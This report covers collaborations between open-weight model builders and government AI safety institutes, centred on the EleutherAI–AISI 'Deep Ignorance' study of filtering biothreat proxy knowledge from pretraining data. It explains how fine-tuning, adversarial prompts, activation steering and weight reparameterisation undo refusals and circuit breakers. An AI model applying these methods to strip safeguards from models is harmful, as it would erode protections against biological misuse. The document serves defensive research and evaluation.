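# Technical collaborations between open-model builders and AI safety institutes

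## Who the open-model builders and the safety institutes are

Open-weight models are AI models whose developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Non-profit research groups such as EleutherAI and large companies such as Meta and DeepSeek release models this way. Since 2023, governments have set up institutes to study the risks of advanced AI. Two of the earliest are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Builders and institutes often disagree about whether a capable model should be made permanently available to the public, but they have worked on the same technical problems. Sometimes they co-author research, and sometimes an institute simply downloads a company's model and tests it.

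### What a developer can publish

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights are the numbers inside that function, usually billions of them, and training sets their values. Anyone with the weights file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the company that made it. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

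Developers of closed-weight models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, keep the weights file on their own servers and let people use the model only through their own interface, like a chat website or an API (a connection for other people's software). Companies that release open-weight models put the file online, but most withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot trace where it learned a given piece of knowledge.

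A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. This lets a researcher search the data for a particular subject, remove it, train again and compare the two models. People use "open source" for both fully open and weights-only releases, which confuses much of the policy debate. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a rigorous science of open-weight risk will need openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

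### The builders

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord. They wanted to build a public counterpart to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered only through its own interface. They published a large training dataset, the Pile, and then a series of models, and in 2023 the group became a non-profit research institute. In a post about *Deep Ignorance*, its study with AISI on filtering training data, EleutherAI complains that most researchers have tried to retrofit safeguards designed for closed models to open ones. It wants safety work that starts from the needs of the open community.

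Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It makes the OLMo family of fully open language models. Hugging Face is a company that runs the main website where developers post open models and others download them. It also trains some models of its own.

Most big commercial releases include only the weights. Meta's Llama series, which started in 2023, made this practice common among large firms. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models) are all Chinese companies. According to Hedlin, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese by September 2026. Governments therefore have the most to test in models from companies in a rival state, but the builder that has worked most closely with a government institute is a small Western non-profit.

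### The institutes and their changing names

The UK government launched the AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff. It monitors AI development, evaluates risks to national security and public safety, and does its own research on safeguards. It cannot legally require companies to hand over models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but note that its access to models depends on the goodwill of the leading companies.

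Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech fell outside the remit. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, but eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus a significant departure from the original mandate. Kyle's claim holds at least for hacking, because the institute has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. Ten days after the renaming, in a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025)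 also promised that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes its original job as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on how to reduce them. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer face such limits.

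Safety testing continued after the change. Under the same statement, CAISI still has to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. The statement also adds more competitive tasks. CAISI is to assess "adversary" AI systems, check them for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) and malign foreign influence, and guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. These tasks give CAISI an interest in what its reports on Chinese models find, though its measurements can still be accurate.

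The third name came from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the president calling the new wording "a much more accurate term". The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* matches Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center's evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both carry the name CAISI.

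The bigger change may be in the center's circumstances. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

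### The dispute over release

The case for open models rests on what people can do with their own copy. Researchers can inspect and modify it, which an interface does not allow. A hospital or law firm can run it on its own machines without sending records to the developer. Users pay only for computing, and no supplier can alter or retire the model they have built on, so a few large companies have less power over everyone else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what safety researchers should work on, lists decentralising power among the benefits. Industry opinion divides roughly by business model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts Meta, NVIDIA and Hugging Face in favour of open weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic in favour of keeping frontier models closed, although OpenAI has also released an open-weight model,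 GPT-OSS.

The case against open release begins with the developer's loss of control. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards that people have bypassed, or withdraw the model. After an open release, it can do none of this to the copies already out, which people can share and run on private machines without monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, also notes that no one can recall weights after release. An earlier update to that review, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), found that people had already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to do harmful tasks or to switch off their safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which favours caution, acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against reading this as proof of safety.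 The worry is largely about future models and the possibility of an irreversible mistake.

The builders and the institutes agree on much of this. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the benefits of open weights at some length and mentions that the institute's own Model Transparency team relies on them. EleutherAI accepts that safeguards borrowed from closed models are trivial to bypass in open ones. The two sides still disagree about how much risk is worth accepting for those benefits, and the answer depends heavily on whether a safeguard can be built into the weights and remain there after they are released.

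### Why refusals come off so easily

Developers train a language model in stages. The largest by far is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. At every step, the training program calculates a loss, −log p(next token | text so far), which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Repeating this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more teaches the model grammar, general knowledge, and any virology or hacking techniques in the text. Many developers finish with annealing, a short stage of training on selected, higher-quality data.

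Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a much smaller dataset. One use is refusal training, in which the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the weights until refusals become likely. This changes how the model responds to a request but does not reliably remove what it learned in pretraining, so the knowledge is still in the weights even when the model refuses.

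Anyone who holds a model's weights can also fine-tune it on examples in which it complies, which weakens its habit of refusing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reviews experiments showing that safety behaviour of this kind is shallow and easy to reverse. Further training on harmless data can even weaken refusals unintentionally. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used it to remove protections too, but a developer can screen or shut down the service.

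A developer can also add an external filter, a second program that blocks dangerous questions before they reach the model, but a user who runs the model at home can leave it out. This is why researchers on open-weight safety care about tamper resistance, meaning how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard by altering a model's weights or internal activity. Circuit breaking, applied after pretraining, is meant to scramble the model's internal response to harmful material. Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a chosen topic before training, so that the model never learns them. EleutherAI's intuition is that a model with no knowledge of bomb-making could give little help to someone building a bomb, even if it never refuses.

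A test that only counts how often an open-weight model refuses dangerous questions is inadequate, because an attacker can tamper with the model to remove those refusals. The Singapore Consensus therefore recommends that worst-case assessments cover malicious fine-tuning. The result of any test also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do, so a low score may only reflect a lack of effort.

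### Joint research, borrowed models and uninvited tests

Builders and institutes have come together in three quite different ways, and it is easy to call all of them "collaboration".

In joint research, a builder and an institute plan the work and publish the results together. The clearest case is the filtering study, which EleutherAI carried out with AISI and the University of Oxford. The team tested proxy knowledge, harmless material related to the dangerous kind, so that it could be fairly open about data and results. Some of the relationships outlasted the project, and five of the study's researchers, including Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal of AISI, also worked on *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Of the three arrangements, only joint research gives much evidence of a builder's attitude, because the builder has to agree to it.

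Safety researchers do not need an agreement with a builder to study its published models. They can download the weights, along with the data and checkpoints if the model is fully open, and run their experiments. The builder may first learn of the work when the paper comes out. Such work is good evidence that openness is useful to safety research, but weak evidence that the builder and the researchers share the same views.

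Government institutes can test an open-weight model without the builder's cooperation because anyone can download the weights. An institute needs the company's consent to examine a closed model before release, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the American arrangements as voluntary. CAISI evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. AISI tested the same model and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for measuring whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack. AISI did not use the developers' hosting services, and its account mentions no help from either company.

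This kind of independence delays testing. In July 2026 AISI said it would test Moonshot's Kimi K3 once the company had put the weights online. AISI can use results from that stage to warn network defenders, but they come too late to affect whether the company releases the model.

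## The EleutherAI and AISI study: filtering the data and training the models

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper by EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, examines whether a developer can remove a dangerous subject from an open-weight model's training data and still get a model that is as good at everything else. Unlike tests of a finished model, filtering the data changes what goes into the model. The team released the paper in August 2025, and the machine learning conference ICLR published it in 2026.

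The experiment is expensive because it requires training one language model from scratch on ordinary data and another on filtered data. EleutherAI thinks this is why nobody had studied the question properly in public. Universities and non-profits could rarely afford to pretrain models. Companies could, but they had competitive reasons to keep their methods private, and some worried about copyright lawsuits.

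### Who did the work and who paid

Ten researchers wrote the paper. Kyle O'Brien, Quentin Anthony and Stella Biderman came from EleutherAI. The other seven were at AISI, and two of them, Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, also belonged to a machine learning group at Oxford.

Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea. O'Brien led the filtering and pretraining, and Stephen Casper of AISI led the work on rival safeguards and the attacks on the finished models. O'Brien and Casper share first authorship and wrote much of the text. Biderman, Gal and Geoffrey Irving advised, and the remaining five helped with technical problems, logistics and writing. In effect, EleutherAI made the models and AISI attacked them. This division suited both organizations because EleutherAI already had its own training software and a model design to reuse, while Casper and Robert Kirk of AISI had already published research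 on tampering attacks.

EleutherAI said a $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs, but the team did not say who paid for it. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, donated the processors that EleutherAI used to develop the filters. The team also thanked Prime Intellect, another computing firm, for help with hardware faults during pretraining. It used Isambard, a British supercomputer maintained by the GW4 group of universities and the Met Office, for the attacks. British public institutions therefore supported at least the attack half of the project, but it is unclear whether AISI also paid for the training.

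EleutherAI's post about the study opens with a disclaimer that its partner institutions may not share its views.

### How the filter works

The main dataset was a version of DCLM, a public collection of English web pages, and contained about 410 million documents. The team wanted to remove documents containing proxy knowledge about biological threats. Having a large language model read every document would have cost too much, so the team ran a very cheap check on all of them and a more careful one on those the first check flagged.

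The check that needs little compute is a blocklist. The makers of the WMDP-Bio test, which the team later used to measure its models' knowledge, had collected 24,453 scientific papers as examples of what a safe model should not know. The team set some of these aside to check the filter and built the final list from 15,231 of them. It used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, then to classify whether each term, taken by itself, was relevant to biological risk. To remove terms too common in general biology, the team kept only those with at least 40% of their appearances in the collected papers. That left 6,178 terms. Many are names of viruses or laboratory materials, but the list also includes the general term "bioinformatics".

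A program then searches each document for these terms. It flags any document that contains two or more of them and keeps the rest. This is plain text matching, which ordinary processors can do quickly.

For the more careful check, the team used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that sorts text into categories, and trained it on 198,184 documents, about a third of which were examples of proxy knowledge. Training on scientific papers alone would have prepared the model poorly for the web, where the same knowledge might appear in a lecture or a news story. The team therefore had a Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, and added about 60,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged and Llama had labelled.

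The classifier estimates the probability that each part of a document contains proxy knowledge, and the filter removes the whole document if any part scores above a threshold. The team set this threshold at 0.0105, or about 1%.

Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 typical documents from the pretraining data:

- About 916 contain fewer than two blocklist terms and go straight into the training set.
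- The blocklist flags the other 84. The developer can delete them all, or run the classifier on them and put back the ones it clears.

The annealing data contains more science, so the blocklist flags about 94 documents in every 1,000. The classifier clears about 44 of those and rejects about 50.

The two main filtered models differ only in how the team handled their annealing data. The Strong Filter deleted everything the blocklist flagged, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The Weak Filter treated the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier on the annealing data, so it removed only 4.96% of those documents. The team replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science about the same. The two filters are more similar than their names suggest, because both models had the same data in pretraining,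 which supplied 500 billion of the 550 billion training tokens.

### What the filter threw away

Most of the deleted documents were probably harmless. Llama labelled about 75,000 of the web documents that the blocklist had flagged and put only about 11% in the proxy category. If that sample was typical, about ten of the 84 flagged documents in the example would belong in that category.

The team deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. EleutherAI looked at random documents that the Weak Filter had removed from the annealing data and found among them a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by Covid, a news story about oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The classifier had also rejected all of these, as one should expect from a 1% threshold. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops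 openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* is therefore wrong to describe the pipeline as removing "only the relevant materials".

It is harder to know what the filter missed. On scientific papers and their rewritten versions, the blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents. The figure stays at 98% when web pages are added, but the blocklist had already flagged all of those pages, so they cannot be used to estimate how many it missed. The team did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough of it would be a huge job. The best evidence that the filter caught enough is indirect, and comes from how little the finished models had learned about the filtered subject.

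### What filtering costs

The team measured cost in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. For one training run, with P parameters and D tokens, it estimated

C = 8.32 × P × D = 8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.50 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations.

The usual rule of thumb uses 6 instead of 8.32. The team's figure is higher mainly because its software saved memory by doing some calculations twice. Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the training total. About half of that came from using Llama to write synthetic training examples for the classifier. Filtering for the main Weak Filter model took only 0.61%, because the team skipped the classifier during pretraining.

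These percentages are based on the amount of arithmetic, not processor time. Filtering used 80 Nvidia H100 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,900 processor-hours, while one training run took about 15,600. Filtering therefore added nearly a fifth to the processor time for a single model. But a developer only has to filter a dataset once to train any number of models on it, and filtering's share should be smaller for larger models.

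### The Deep Ignorance models

Every model in the study has 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as Pythia 6.9B, which EleutherAI published in 2023. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and annealing used another 50 billion tokens. Half of the annealing data was fresh web text, and most of the rest came from academic papers, Wikipedia and a large set of worked instructions and questions. The team followed the recipe from Ai2's OLMo 2 but included more science, so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for a filter to make a visible difference. Each full run took about five days on 128 H100s.

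The team used the same training settings for every model apart from the filtering. Filtering leaves less text, so the team repeated a little of the filtered models' data to reach the same 550 billion tokens. The team can therefore attribute large differences between the models to the missing documents. Small differences are less reliable, because the team published only one model for each recipe and two runs of the same recipe can produce slightly different models.

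The web page for the baseline model, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists 18 models. Some have milder filters, and some add circuit breaking. Most come with intermediate checkpoints, 101 for each pretraining run and 11 for each annealing run. The team also published its code and training data, which makes the models fully open. The only material it withheld, as a precaution, was the set of documents the filter had removed.

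The team trained two of the 18 models to test whether teaching a model false facts might make it more ignorant than leaving facts out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the biology papers with wrong details, and the team mixed the results into the annealing data. The approach failed, raising the models' scores on many of the tests. The team suspected that the biology-like text had made the models better at spotting plausible answers. If so, the tests were flawed as well as the idea.

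### The test and its shortcuts

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions written by subject experts, on topics including virology, reverse genetics, viral vectors and the history of bioweapons. A high score does not show that a model could help someone make a weapon, because the questions test only proxy knowledge and not the practical and planning skills that making one would take.

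Random guessing would score 25%, but EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, presumably because question writers tend to put more care and detail into the correct option. A model that learns patterns like this can appear to know more than it does.

To measure the problem, the team gave three models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.67% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three were right on the same 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The team removed the 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the Robust subset.

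It also made a second version in which the model never gets to compare the options. In this cloze version, a program gives the model the question followed by one possible answer, and calculates how likely the model finds that answer:

score(answer) = (1/n) × [log p(token 1 | question) + … + log p(token n | question and earlier tokens)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and dividing by it keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they are short. The program repeats this for all four answers and takes the one with the highest score as the model's choice. The team dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and D" as an answer, leaving 1,076.

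### Scores before any attack

The table combines WMDP-Bio results from the paper with the scores EleutherAI lists for the released models. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 school and professional subjects, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most sensible way to continue a description. A good safeguard lowers the WMDP-Bio score while keeping the other scores high.

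| Test | Unfiltered | Weak Filter | Strong Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.79% | 41.16% | 39.91% |
| WMDP-Bio, the 405 shortcut questions | 73.33% | 56.79% | 49.14% |
| WMDP-Bio Robust | 42.97% | 33.99% | 35.37% |
| WMDP-Bio cloze | 36.34% | 26.77% | 24.44% |
| MMLU | 44.92% | 44.82% | 43.21% |
| PIQA | 76.44% | 76.88% | 75.73% |
| LAMBADA | 47.08% | 54.05% | 47.29% |
| HellaSwag | 55.75% | 55.78% | 55.90% |

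On the cloze version of the test, both filtered models score at about chance. On the Robust questions, they score nine or ten points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. EleutherAI's claim that its best filters reduce scores to nearly random is therefore accurate for the cloze version but somewhat overstated for the Robust questions.

The remaining nine or ten points may not reflect any knowledge, because the Robust questions still contain shortcuts. Llama 3.3 got about 696 questions right without reading them. The team removed 405 of those, but Llama 3.3 still got about 291 of the other 868 right, or 34%. The filtered models scored about the same when they could read the questions. They are much smaller than Llama 3.3 and may be worse at guessing, so this does not prove that they know nothing, but the cloze results also suggest it.

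The filter might also have lowered scores by removing exam-style text, leaving the models bad at multiple choice in general. The team checked this by training the unfiltered and Weak Filter models further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the Robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points.

Filtering had little effect on general ability. The Weak Filter model has a higher average score than the unfiltered model, but nearly all of the difference comes from LAMBADA, where scores are erratic. Elsewhere in the paper, the team reports a LAMBADA score of 51.87% for the unfiltered model, almost five points higher than in the table. Without LAMBADA, the Weak Filter model is level with the unfiltered model, and the Strong Filter model is less than a point behind.

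This surprised the team, given how much harmless text the filter had removed. EleutherAI became more worried about filtering too little than too much. Results from one of the extra models support more moderate filtering. To train it, the team ran the classifier on both stages of the data and raised its threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, so that the filter removed just 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents. The model scored 38.02% on the Robust questions and 29.37% on the cloze version, an average reduction about three-fifths as large as the Strong Filter's. Models seem to learn most of the tested knowledge from a small number of documents, and a better classifier might get the full effect while removing far less.

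Circuit breaking lowered the unfiltered model's score on the Robust questions to 29.49%, further than either filter did, and a version with extra adversarial training lowered it to 27.42%. Neither method needed a new pretraining run, so filtering would hardly be worth the trouble if nobody ever altered a model's weights. The argument for filtering is that it held up far better than these methods after someone tampered with the model.

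### How far the results reach

These models are weak, even for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of its computing budget on filtering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, scores 72.43% on the same test. A commercial model trains on many times more text, which would include more of the material a filter misses, so the same pipeline might not limit its knowledge as much.

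The models also have no instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. EleutherAI warns that they often repeat themselves and do not follow requests. The team could test them with exam questions, but could not find out whether filtering makes a working assistant less useful to someone with bad intentions or to a well-meaning medical researcher.

Another weakness is that the filter and the test share sources. The WMDP papers used to compile the blocklist and train the classifier include the papers on which the exam questions were based, so the filter was very well suited to removing the material this exam covers. A developer who wanted to filter a different subject would first need thousands of expert-chosen examples, and might not have a test that matched them so closely.

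It is also unclear which other subjects filtering would work for. The team suspects that it suits precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not general tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. Hacking is a difficult case because much of it overlaps with ordinary programming. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, wrote that the two are plausibly difficult to separate, but had expected the same of biology.

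One reader who replied to O'Brien's announcement of the study raised the more basic objection that a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing facts from the general science it still has. The reader argued that the only way to prevent this would be to make the model worse at science or reasoning. The study cannot settle the question because its models have only 6.9 billion parameters and score 45% on MMLU. O'Brien now thinks that aggressive filtering may work for a while but will stop working as models improve, and worries that the paper made it look too promising.

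## The EleutherAI and AISI study: what happened when the models were attacked

A filtered model initially lacks knowledge of the removed subject, but anyone who downloads it can try to train it on that subject. *Deep Ignorance* assumes an attacker who has the weights and can change them freely, without the developer monitoring. The attacker's goal is to raise the model's score on WMDP-Bio, the test of proxy knowledge about biological threats.

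EleutherAI set a fairly modest standard for the defence, calling filtering tamper-resistant if the filtered model still scores below the baseline after the attack. It uses "robustness" to mean surviving any amount of training on good data, and does not expect filtering to achieve this. It hopes tamper resistance will be enough against people who have little data.

Earlier safeguards had not met even this standard. Fine-tuning undid them within several hundred steps, each on a small batch of text.

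### The rival safeguards

The team compared filtering with two methods that a developer can apply to a finished model. It chose circuit breaking because earlier benchmarking had ranked it as the best defence against tampering. It left out TAR, another well-known method, which takes a lot of compute and is unreliable. In earlier tests, TAR had not held up well against fine-tuning and had damaged the models' ordinary abilities.

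Both methods work on activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next as the model reads a text. The models in this study have 32 layers. Circuit breaking changes the activations for text on an unwanted subject and leaves the rest alone.

The developer needs one collection of harmless text and one of harmful text, and keeps a copy of the original model for comparison. Training then adjusts small add-on sets of weights, called low-rank adapters, at several layers (six in this study). In outline, it minimises

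loss = a × distance(new, old) on harmless text + b × max(0, cos(new, old)) on harmful text

Here "old" and "new" are the activations of the original and altered models for the same text, and a and b set the balance between the two aims. The first part is small when the altered model handles harmless text as the original does. The second part uses the cosine between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Pushing it to 0 gives the later layers activations that have little relation to the ones they normally use, which disrupts the model's handling of the subject.

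At each step of latent adversarial training, a program searches for changes to the model's activations that would make it produce the unwanted answer. The developer then updates the weights so that the model behaves acceptably despite those changes. The team added this method to circuit breaking, with four rounds of search per training step. The combination performed about as well overall as circuit breaking alone, but tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better.

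### Attacks that leave the weights alone

The simplest attack put 16 other exam questions and their answers before the real question. A more elaborate attack used a computer search to find a string of tokens that pushed the model towards correct answers. On average, filtering resisted the token string better than circuit breaking did. Circuit breaking was better at resisting the example questions, although the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one.

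Another attack altered the models' activations directly, using changes the team had tuned on 32 practice questions. It worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on the Robust multiple-choice questions, the only case in which they were not the most resistant. The filtered models resisted the attack on the cloze version, where the model never sees the options side by side.

The team suspects the attack found a general trick for choosing between options. This seems likely, because 32 practice questions cannot contain the facts needed to answer hundreds of others. If the attack had brought out hidden biology knowledge, the cloze scores should have risen too. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to both this attack and the worked examples.

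### Fine-tuning on harmless text

In the most telling experiment, the team fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of biology papers, with the same settings as in its main attack. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without the adversarial training, but the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change.

General encyclopedia articles are very unlikely to have taught the circuit-broken models specialised virology. The models must already have had that knowledge, and ordinary training was enough to restore access to it. The filtered models had no such knowledge for the same training to restore.

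Organisations often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and could accidentally remove the safeguard from a circuit-broken model by doing so. An attacker could remove it without any documents about the dangerous subject.

### Fine-tuning on the removed subject

For the main attack, the team trained the models on the WMDP papers, the source of the exam questions. They ran the attack four times on each model, updating all the weights in two runs and training only adapters in the other two. Each run went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps.

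Ten thousand steps is less than it sounds. Each one covered about 30,000 tokens, while a single step of the original pretraining covered 4.2 million. All the text in the attack would fill only about 73 pretraining steps. Compared with the 550 billion tokens of the full training run, it comes to

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055%,

or one token for every 1,800.

Every model's score rose under attack, but the filtered models still ended noticeably lower than the unfiltered model, which the team had attacked in the same way. The circuit-broken model returned to baseline levels after only minor tampering. EleutherAI published these results as curves and did not give the final scores or the step at which circuit breaking failed. It reports that filtering outperformed the other methods by more than an order of magnitude, which would mean those methods failed before step 1,000.

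The attack was also larger than any the team found in earlier work on models of at least a billion parameters. Measured as steps multiplied by examples per step, it came to 160,000, about two and a half times the maximum of 64,000 in the earlier tests. The tenfold figure is the margin over rival safeguards.

The University of Oxford overstated the result when it announced that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The filtered models scored higher as the attack went on, so they could learn the subject from the papers, but they learned less than the unfiltered model did from the same amount of training.

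For the conference version of the paper, EleutherAI also fine-tuned models on the 80,000 removed documents that its classifier had rated most likely to contain proxy knowledge. Training on 150 million tokens of these documents raised scores less than training on the same amount of text from the expert-chosen WMDP papers, especially on the cloze test. The team expects the gap to narrow if an attacker has everything the filter removed.

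### Below the baseline, or back to normal?

O'Brien wrote in 2025 that the attacked models' performance was "still well below the no-filtering baseline", but a later paper with several AISI authors seems to contradict this. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, write that it takes up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, to "recover the lost performance" of the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model. They were describing the same experiment, which they had not repeated.

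Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. O'Brien compares the filtered models with an unfiltered model that the team also fine-tuned on the papers, so the baseline rose during training. The unfiltered model scored 36.34% on the cloze test before any attack, and the scale of EleutherAI's graph runs up to 45%. In their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues consider a filtered model recovered once it matches an unfiltered model that has had no extra training. By that standard, the filtered models here would need to score 36.34%.

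Both statements could be true. The filtered models started at about 24% and 27% on this test. If one of them rose to 36%, it would have recovered all the performance it lost to filtering but would still score below an unfiltered model trained on the same papers.

Whether a filtered model reached 36.34% is less certain, since EleutherAI gave no final scores. "Recover" is a stronger word than any in the study's text. O'Brien's wording is accurate for the comparison the team made, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the attacks added no knowledge to the models.

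A developer deciding whether to filter should compare the filtered and unfiltered models after both have been attacked, because an attacker could fine-tune an unfiltered release as well. That comparison favours filtering. Someone who wants to know how long the safeguard lasts should instead compare the attacked filtered model with the unfiltered model before any attack, which shows how much fine-tuning it takes to recover what the developer left out.

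### Retests by other researchers

EleutherAI invited others to attack its models and warned that its own attacks could show only a lower bound on what a better attacker might achieve. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the released unfiltered and Strong Filter models. Their attack was much shorter than EleutherAI's, at 293 updates, and they measured accuracy on both the WMDP-Bio questions used for training and held-out ones.

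They also exploited the fact that a neural network can give exactly the same answers with different sets of weights. Fine-tuning changes those answers faster when it starts from some sets than from others. Using a conversion that took little compute and no extra data or training, they made a version of the filtered model that learned faster and a version of the unfiltered model that learned more slowly. The table shows the average accuracy over three runs.

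| Model after the short attack | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong Filter, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong Filter, faster version | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, slower version | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The first two rows support O'Brien. After the same attack on both models as released, the filtered model scored almost 15 points lower than the unfiltered one on held-out questions. It also scored below the 52.79% that the unfiltered model got on the whole exam before any attack, although the sets of questions differ.

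The faster version weakens the case for filtering. It caught up with the unfiltered model on the training questions and cut the gap on the held-out ones to six points. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original resistance was just an artifact of how the model's weights happened to represent it. That conclusion is too strong for the held-out results. The six-point gap may be real, though it is hard to distinguish from zero when the three runs with the faster version had a standard deviation of five points. No attacker would want the slower version, but it shows that, in principle, slow learning alone does not prove that a developer has removed anything.

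Rosati and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They construct a simple model that contains no information about the forbidden answers and show that a single training step can teach it those answers. So even proof that the filter had caught everything would not show that relearning takes long. Guaranteeing slow relearning would require some limit on how training can proceed, which filtering does not provide.

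Filtering may also no longer be the safeguard that is hardest to undo. *DETER* (2026) reports a method that suppresses an unwanted subject during pretraining. Undoing it took substantially more fine-tuning on medical text than undoing filtering did. The largest models tested had only about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and even these caught up with an unfiltered model well before the attack reached 0.08% of the amount of training used in pretraining. That is not far from the 0.055% in EleutherAI's attack.

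### Putting the answer in the prompt

Users can supply facts that a model did not learn in training, and many assistants can now look them up on the web. The team therefore tested whether the filtered models could use biology information that appeared in the prompt.

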